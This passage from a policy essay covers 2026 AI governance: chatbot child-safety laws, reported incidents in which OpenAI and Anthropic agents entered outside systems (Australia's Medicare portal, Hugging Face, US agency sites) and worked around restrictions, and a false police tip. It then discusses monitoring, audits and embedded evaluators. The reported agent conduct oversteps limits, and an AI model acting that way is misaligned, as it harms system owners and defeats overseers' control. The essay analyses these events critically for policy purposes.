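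California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps like Character.AI. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it might in effect ban chatbots for minors.

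Common Sense Media, the children's media group that sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in sponsoring a ballot measure. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors paused it. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bills legislators introduced instead sought to build on the measure's framework. OpenAI, which was facing lawsuits over a child's death, thus helped shape the rules that followed, although they are stricter than SB 243 in almost every respect.

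One of those bills became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with a second law that also amends SB 243. They write that no other American law requires companion-chatbot operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. The table draws on their account and on *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

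| | SB 243 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| When protections for minors apply | When the operator knows that a user is a minor | Unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | For a child in imminent danger, an alert to a linked parent or a direct way to reach a crisis line |
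| Time spent chatting | A reminder to take a break every three hours | Default limits on a child's chat time |
| Outside checks | Yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | Independent child safety audits, plus the operator's own risk assessment before release |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom a violation injures | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |

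Asking users to type in their age will not satisfy Adam's Law. An app will usually receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. On a website, where that signal may be missing, the attorney general's proposed rules would allow methods such as facial analysis or an identity document. These checks protect children who would have lied about their age, but they also require adults to give up some privacy. Some companies may exclude children altogether, because doing so exempts them from most of the other duties.

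The duty about imminent danger is weaker than it looks, because an operator can meet it either by alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's or by giving the child a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. An operator that chose the second option could do much the same, and the parents would still not know. Other parts of the law would have changed more in a case like his. The law bars a child's chatbot from keeping a persistent memory of earlier conversations by default, which makes the chatbot less likely to become a confidant over several months. The company must also evaluate the risk of severe psychological harm to children before release.

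Colorado passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in the same session in which it replaced its law on automated decisions. Eichen and Leong note that the chatbot law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public. The attorney general's draft rules, published in August 2026, would accept largely the same methods as California's.

### How many people talk to chatbots about suicide

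In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that the figures might change as its methods improved. It also said that its newest model gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version, on a test that OpenAI wrote and graded itself.

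The 1.2 million figure is useful evidence of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT makes them worse, since it would look the same whether the chatbot was preventing suicides or causing them. Roughly 727,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. About a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT, so about 1,400 of its users would be expected to die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have left transcripts. (Altman made nearly the same calculation in an interview in September 2025.) The real number could be higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users are younger than the world's population and live in different places.

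A link between heavy chatbot use and distress could run in either direction, because people who feel worse may talk to chatbots more. An experiment could show which causes the other, but suicide is too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to chat, so the trial could not show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

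Chatbots may help some people too. A survey that McBain and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 found that about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental-health advice, and most of those users called the advice helpful. Their opinion is weak evidence that the advice worked, but a law that drove them away could also do harm. Companies could learn more by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users first, then comparing how often people in each group went on to contact a crisis line. SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will have the same limitation as OpenAI's estimate, because a rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection.

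### What the companies were testing for

The argument that planning for future AI risks crowds out work on present harms is stronger for the AI companies than it was for Colorado or Brussels. OpenAI's 2023 framework for catastrophic risks required the company to track whether its models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, persuade people, or act autonomously. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o named emotional reliance on the model as a subject for further study. OpenAI did not say it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for every new model until October 2025, after Adam's death and his parents' lawsuit.

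So the company knew of the risk and gave it lower priority than others. But it already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance is harder to test because it develops over weeks. The Raines instead say OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o before a rival product from Google. If they are right, competition curtailed every kind of testing, including the tests for catastrophic risks. Discovery could show which explanation is better, since budgets and emails from those months would record what the safety staff asked for and what they got.

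Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI's founders promoted their service by saying it would power the adoption of "personalized superintelligence". This fits O'Sullivan's complaint that grand talk about the future helps companies avoid questions about the present, though the pitch was more likely aimed at investors. There is less sign that planning for future AI has crowded out present harms in California's legislature. Newsom signed the state's frontier-model law and SB 243 two weeks apart, and the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of Adam's Law, calling Adam's death "a warning". In his case, legislators had a name, a transcript and parents willing to testify, which no rejected job applicant has been able to give them.

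## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the voluntary White House accord

Unlike the chatbots in the teenagers' cases, AI agents can affect people who never chose to use them. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out long tasks by itself using websites and other software. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 29 September the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety accord alongside President Trump. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

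### The intrusions and how long they stayed hidden

The Medicare case was one of several. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a commentary sharply critical of the companies, that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the world's largest platform for open AI models, in July. Around mid-year the agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the capital markets. OpenAI did not notice those two intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent lab. Görgen dates a further intrusion to 20 September, weeks after OpenAI had announced new safeguards.

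Anthropic reported incidents of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, while staff were testing it or using it internally. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

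In one of the Anthropic cases, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip seems to have done almost no harm, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them to an innocent person.

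| Incident | Date in 2026 | How it came to light | When the affected body knew | Delay | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 10 September | 72 to 101 days | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | Public by 23 July | By 23 July | 22 days at most | Members of the US House proposed a shutdown law |
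| OpenAI agents on Commerce and SEC websites | Middle of the year | Transluce found it | OpenAI confirmed it publicly by 26 September | Up to about two to four months | Trump said the Justice Department and FBI would handle regulatory issues |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic found it | About September | About two months | The police criticised the delay |

Some figures are ranges because the dates are known only to the month. The figure for the US government websites is based on reading "the middle of the year" as June or July.

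In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between one and three months to learn of its agent's intrusion, then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. If each undated event fell in the middle of its month, the two stages took 61 and 26 days. A rule requiring the company to report within three days of discovering the intrusion would then have shortened the 87-day delay by 23 days. Better monitoring could have shortened it far more. A reporting deadline alone would not have helped with the Commerce and SEC websites, because a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if the company doesn't notice the intrusion.

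OpenAI also handled the notification badly. Görgen writes that it told the Australian government about the Medicare case through a public mailbox, and a few days later left the case off a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. OpenAI has since apologised. Görgen says that the companies "concealed" their incidents. The word is fair for the Medicare omission if it was deliberate, but not for the incidents involving US government websites, which OpenAI had not noticed.

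The *New York Times* reported that months before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI employees had told managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails, which are stronger evidence than the memories of unhappy staff. If the report is right, OpenAI knew about the problem and could have fixed it by testing more slowly.

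### Few duties to report

No law seems to have clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia what its agent had done. California's SB 53, which was in force throughout, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But when a developer loses control of a model, the duty applies only if somebody dies or is injured, and none of the accounts of these incidents mentions an injury.

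SB 53 requires developers to report models that deceive them in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and this duty might have applied. The law exempts only tests designed to provoke such deception, so an ordinary test that went wrong could still count. The answer depends on what the agents did, if anything, to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and on whether entering a health portal makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI is best placed to know the facts, and it also decides, at least at first, whether to report them. Even a prompt report would have gone to California officials, and SB 53 does not require anyone to pass it on to the owner of the system the agents entered.

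The law is even less likely to apply to the Philadelphia tip, because a small model such as Haiku 4.5 may fall below SB 53's computing power threshold, and New York's 72-hour deadline does not take effect until 2027.

The code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. But if the Act does not cover models that escape during testing, the reporting duty would not apply in the period when a poorly understood model is likely to do something unexpected.

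Ordinary data-breach laws do not fill the gap, because they mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. In Australia, for example, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. This works when the organisation's own technicians are the first to notice a break-in. But in the Medicare case, the company whose software had broken in knew about it first, and the government could not assess the breach until it found out.

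Computer-crime laws punish hacking but don't generally require the hacker to report it, and many apply only to people who acted knowingly or intentionally. A prosecutor would have to show that a person at OpenAI had the necessary intent, but apparently nobody there asked for the intrusion.

A civil suit may be easier. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Another California law, AB 316, supports them on this point. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomous behaviour. The plaintiffs must still prove everything else, including who suffered what loss. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors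 of possible "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### What the six companies promised

On 29 September Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted about 20 technology executives and investors at a White House lunch. Afterwards Trump published the agreement, which he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

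The second title can mislead because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. On the same day, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Görgen notes that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI and gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a new one. Until the definition changes, software that ranks CVs counts as "super intelligence" in American government documents. The order contains no provision on risk.

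Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list these signatories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch, but his company is not among them. Each company is to take four steps:

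1. introduce internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. give a team enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering outside systems;
3. hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
4. set up a committee of its board of directors to review the internal and external reports.

The reports go to the board, but no public authority receives them and the companies do not have to publish them. New York City's hiring law is weak, but it at least requires employers to post a summary of the audit where applicants can read it.

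The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding". Johnson said a company that breaks it would face "consequences" but did not say what they would be. When asked who would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. This may be the most obvious way to give a voluntary commitment some legal force, although the commission would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers.

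California law offers another possible way to enforce the accord. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and penalises them if they don't. A company that wrote the accord's controls into its framework would turn a moral obligation into one the state could enforce. The accord doesn't require companies to do this, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

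### The bill that failed on the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, the mandatory-review bill. He sought unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

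One senator was enough to stop the bill, so the result is weak evidence of how many supported it. The accord may not have caused the bill's failure either, since *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning that negotiations between the parties had stalled. Warner said he would keep pushing, but expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the 3 November elections.

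Members of the House had responded earlier. By 23 July they had introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsors included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face intrusion. A shutdown power could be very useful in an emergency that officials know about, but it would not have helped with the Medicare intrusion in June, when even OpenAI did not know that it had happened.

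Many campaign groups wanted Congress to go further. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for independent audits that companies cannot refuse. The groups accept that voluntary openness is progress, but argue that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also ask Congress not to replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one.

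### Deadlines in December and a planned industry body

The accord had no timetable for its first two months. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on one. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

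| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

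These are early steps. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 will have met its deadline, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only a goal. The companies will also write their own minimum standards after hiring the auditors meant to check the controls. An auditor could find that a company fully meets its standards but be unable to tell whether those standards would have stopped an agent from entering a health portal.

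The largest developers were working on common rules before the White House lunch. Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting to create an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the companies would have to build it without the government, according to Görgen. When Görgen wrote, at the start of October, it was unclear whether the accord would absorb the new body or exist alongside it.

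The Standards Authority's planned work includes defining how companies should report incidents. Common definitions would help regulators and researchers compare incidents, which they can't do if one company counts an event as an intrusion and another calls it a testing error. But the companies have an interest in a narrow definition. The drafters could decide, for instance, that an agent that enters a government website without changing anything has not caused an incident. The website's owner might disagree, but there is no sign so far that owners will have a vote on the definition.

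### Is the accord better than nothing?

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The Senate could not agree on a bill, and the audits that Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. If the companies keep to the December timetable, their auditors will be in place at least a year earlier. The second step also addresses the main weakness in the Medicare case. A team that watches agents closely and has the authority to stop them could have shortened the delay more than a reporting law would have.

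Supporters also think the companies understand the technology better than anyone else. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation that makes models safer.

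The argument from expertise has a limit, however. OpenAI knew more about its agents than anyone else but still missed intrusions that outside researchers found. Its staff knew enough to see that monitoring was inadequate, but apparently lacked the authority to delay a release. The accord's second step could help with authority if a company takes it seriously, but that would still be up to managers under pressure from a rival's launch.

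A voluntary agreement might also lead to a law. The accord's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though with some questions still open. Companies that already pay for audits would have less to lose from a law requiring them, and might want one so that competitors who did not sign have to bear the same cost. But the accord is the second voluntary arrangement in two months, which looks more like a substitute for legislation than preparation for it. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and said earlier on the day of the lunch that he would never "stifle" the technology. Leading AI companies discussed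 the first arrangement, a voluntary framework, at the White House in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish that framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

Critics have attacked the accord's wording as well as its lack of force. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking disclosures. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

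Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but the accord gives them no access to each other's records, and a company with embarrassing incidents of its own has a reason not to start doing so. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves without a law. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, presumably to its own disadvantage. But the public can't tell how often companies face such a choice and release the model anyway.

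If the accord had been fully in force in June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring team might have noticed the Medicare intrusion within days. Its auditor might have confirmed what employees had said about testing, and the board committee would have read the auditor's report. The board could then have slowed the tests or decided that the release schedule came first. Either way, the accord would not have required anyone to tell Australia. The accord is probably better than having no safeguards inside the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since also agreed to admit embedded assessors from outside organisations. But it gives no information or remedy to the people whose systems an agent enters.

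### Present harms of a kind that researchers had predicted

Researchers worried about advanced AI had warned about this sort of behaviour long before anyone could build such agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, try to break into other machines, because more resources help with almost any goal. Agents did break into other organisations' machines in 2026, but that does not prove Omohundro was right about the reason. Anthropic's finding that Claude usually worked around a restriction suggests a narrower problem, in which a system pursues its task and treats barriers as obstacles to get past. This is much less alarming than a machine gathering resources for itself, but an agent that ignores small barriers in pursuit of small tasks still gives reason to worry about what a stronger one would do.

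The victims, though, were identifiable organisations in the present, so the incidents do not fit neatly into a division between present harms from ordinary software and distant dangers from powerful models. Existing laws also fit them poorly. Use-based rules cover decisions such as hiring and lending, and an agent that ends up on a government website during a test makes no such decision. Model-based laws cover the developer, but legislators wrote their reporting duties mainly with death and enormous losses in mind. Even the term "deployed AI" fits badly, since some of the systems put outsiders at risk before the companies had released them.

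The power of the model was not always what mattered, either. A small model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Both it and OpenAI's agents had access to the live internet, and in both cases the company took a long time to notice what they had done there.

Attention to distant risk does not explain the failures at OpenAI. The emails described by the *New York Times* show managers hurrying to meet a release schedule, which would have reduced every kind of testing. Transluce, which found the intrusions at the Commerce Department and the SEC, studies how to understand and oversee AI systems, and that work matters for stronger models too. Groups from both sides of the old dispute signed the September letter to the Senate, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety,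 which organised that year's extinction statement.

O'Sullivan could still find support for his argument in the letter. Its minimum demands all concern advanced AI, while protections for children who use chatbots appear near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". If Congress met only the minimum demands, frontier models would have binding standards, but the families suing OpenAI would gain little.

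He could also point to the catastrophe thresholds in the frontier laws. California's legislators were thinking about disasters, so the reporting duty in SB 53 leaves out an intrusion into a health portal that injured nobody. SB 53 didn't remove any protection, since developers had no such duty before. But the legislators wrote a reporting law for AI that escapes its developer's control, and the first widely known cases mostly fell outside it. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, and to tell the owner, would have covered the intrusions into Medicare, Hugging Face and the US government websites once OpenAI knew of them. It would also have given officials much earlier evidence of how often developers lose control of their agents.

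## Institutions and roles that could fill the gap

A comparison from early 2026 scored 21 prominent AI governance documents on how they address 29 kinds of risk. The documents included the EU AI Act, the declaration from the 2023 British summit and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for setting out specific measures, and 3 for backing those measures with, for example, audits, penalties or an oversight body. The average score was 0.64. With the risks grouped into eight categories, 58 percent of the scores were 0, 30 percent were 1, 10 percent were 2 and 2 percent were 3. Nearly all the 3s went to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

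The 2 percent figure is weak evidence. Twenty-one documents were scored in eight categories, for 168 scores in all, so 2 percent is three or four scores. The documents include declarations and company policies, which carry no legal penalties, so the share of 3s was bound to be low. One person did the scoring, and some of the reported results are inconsistent. The author reports that no company policy scored 3 on any risk but gives Anthropic's an average of 2.3 for alignment and control, which is impossible if none of its scores exceeded 2. The comparison also leaves out laws that aren't about AI, such as the discrimination law behind the Workday case. A 3 also doesn't mean that enforcement works, since New York City's hiring law would presumably earn one for having fines and an agency to impose them.

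Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, compared with 0.30 for economic risks and 0.35 for risks to people and society. O'Sullivan might see this as crowding out. The author attributes the gap to writers covering the risks they already have tools for. An AI company, for example, can test a model but cannot run a labour ministry. The author also chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which alone would produce some of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that there are many written principles but few bodies able to check on companies.

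### California's verifiers and auditor registry

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of third-party AI auditors. He linked the laws to "concerns raised in recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will choose auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 it must publish what applicants have to show and decide when it can suspend or remove a verifier. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. A verifier may assess the risks of any AI system or model, whatever its size or use. One could test whether a frontier model can hack into other systems,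 and another could test a hiring tool for age bias.

AB 1405 covers a wider group, anyone who checks whether a company's internal controls for AI satisfy state law. By 1 January 2029 the agency must open a public online registry, and from that day nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering. Auditors must describe their methods, keep records for ten years and give the client a signed report listing the deficiencies they found and anything they could not examine (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must have the skills for the job but do not have to pass a test before registering.

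Under SB 813, no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Legislators had removed audit requirements from earlier drafts of SB 53 and SB 243, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Adam's Law does require child safety audits of companion chatbots, and Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But a California employer can still use hiring software that no outsider has examined.

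The findings can also stay private. A verifier's yearly report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, funding and governance, not what it found at any company. A registered auditor's report goes to the client. Some employers in New York City paid for bias audits and did not publish them, and neither California law would stop a company from doing the same.

An early version of SB 813 would have given private bodies much more power by letting them certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate to gain a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A bereaved family would then have had to overcome that presumption before a jury. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This was a good change, because lawsuits have so far put more pressure on chatbot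 companies than any regulator has.

Supporters see the laws as groundwork. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, Citizen Portal reports. OpenAI, which had declined to endorse some earlier California AI bills, backed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer Congress to require assessments nationally, but thinks California can help establish the rules until it does.

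Opponents mostly objected to the timing. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a registry without clear standards would spread audits of doubtful quality and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said the laws would add California rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Chamber has a point about quality, since customers who haven't read the law may mistake a registration number for a seal of approval. But New York City required audits before anyone had settled who was qualified to do them, and its experience suggests that waiting for the market to produce standards is not obviously better. The 2028 and 2029 deadlines also leave time for standards to develop.

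### When the company pays its auditor

Both laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, allow a company to choose and pay its own auditor. SB 813 forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors with interests or relationships likely to impair their independence, but reasonable pay does not by itself count as such an interest.

These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a critical one. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and usually keeps the same firm for five years. In the first year, the auditor discovers that nobody is watching what the developer's agents do during tests. It will receive that year's fee whatever it writes, but a critical report could lose it the next four years of work, worth $8 million. Even if the developer never threatens it, the auditor has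 a reason to write "monitoring could be strengthened" instead of "there is no monitoring".

Jobs with clients create a similar problem. An early draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The final law only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting a job with that client while they are still working on the audit.

One remedy is to stop companies from paying their auditors directly. In a policy framework published in June 2026 and quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic suggests funding evaluators with public money or through a common fund. If developers paid into the fund and a public body assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose business by writing a harsh report. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed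 verifier twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer a case to the attorney general. The company would still pay, but an auditor that softened a report would risk its licence if the centre found out.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company and compared their role to that of the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this access had begun for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish,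 as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. METR did publish a conclusion that month that was unwelcome to Anthropic,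 that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Sam Altman had promised similar access to OpenAI in September, but the pilot that began in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its access publicly.

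NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot gives assessors much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet that promise. The pilot may be enough to satisfy the White House accord, which asks for much less.

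There is a good reason to want assessors inside AI companies. Outside testers used to see a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also show little about whether a company monitors its agents or how it responds to an alarm. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits what happened in 2026.

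The comparison with bank supervisors is much weaker. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. The objection about authority seems right, since a bank supervisor works for a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. The objection about ties is harder to act on. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The independence rules for accountants might disqualify it, but few people understand frontier models, and most of them know one another. Repeatable tests, which Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has called for, would help by letting a second team check the first team's results.

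### Investigating incidents and settling complaints

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil plane crashes, offers a different model. It can demand evidence, and it publishes what it believes caused the crash and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Its conclusions about the cause cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to be defensive. In a 2016 article in the journal *PNAS*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed similar independent oversight of algorithms.

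An AI investigator could have asked OpenAI why it took so long to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal. It could also have compared that case with the intrusions at Hugging Face and the US government websites to see whether one weakness explained them all. The companies have done some of this themselves, but they decide what to publish.

The main weakness is that an investigator can only look into incidents it hears about. Airlines must report crashes at once and could hardly hide one, whereas an agent can enter a website without anyone noticing. Lehane's essay of 9 September called for a law requiring companies to give prompt written notice when their models get past another organisation's security during development or testing and "materially" access, alter or destroy what it protects. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion the next day. Such a law would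 be more useful if the notice also went to the investigator, and if the company were not the only judge of what was material.

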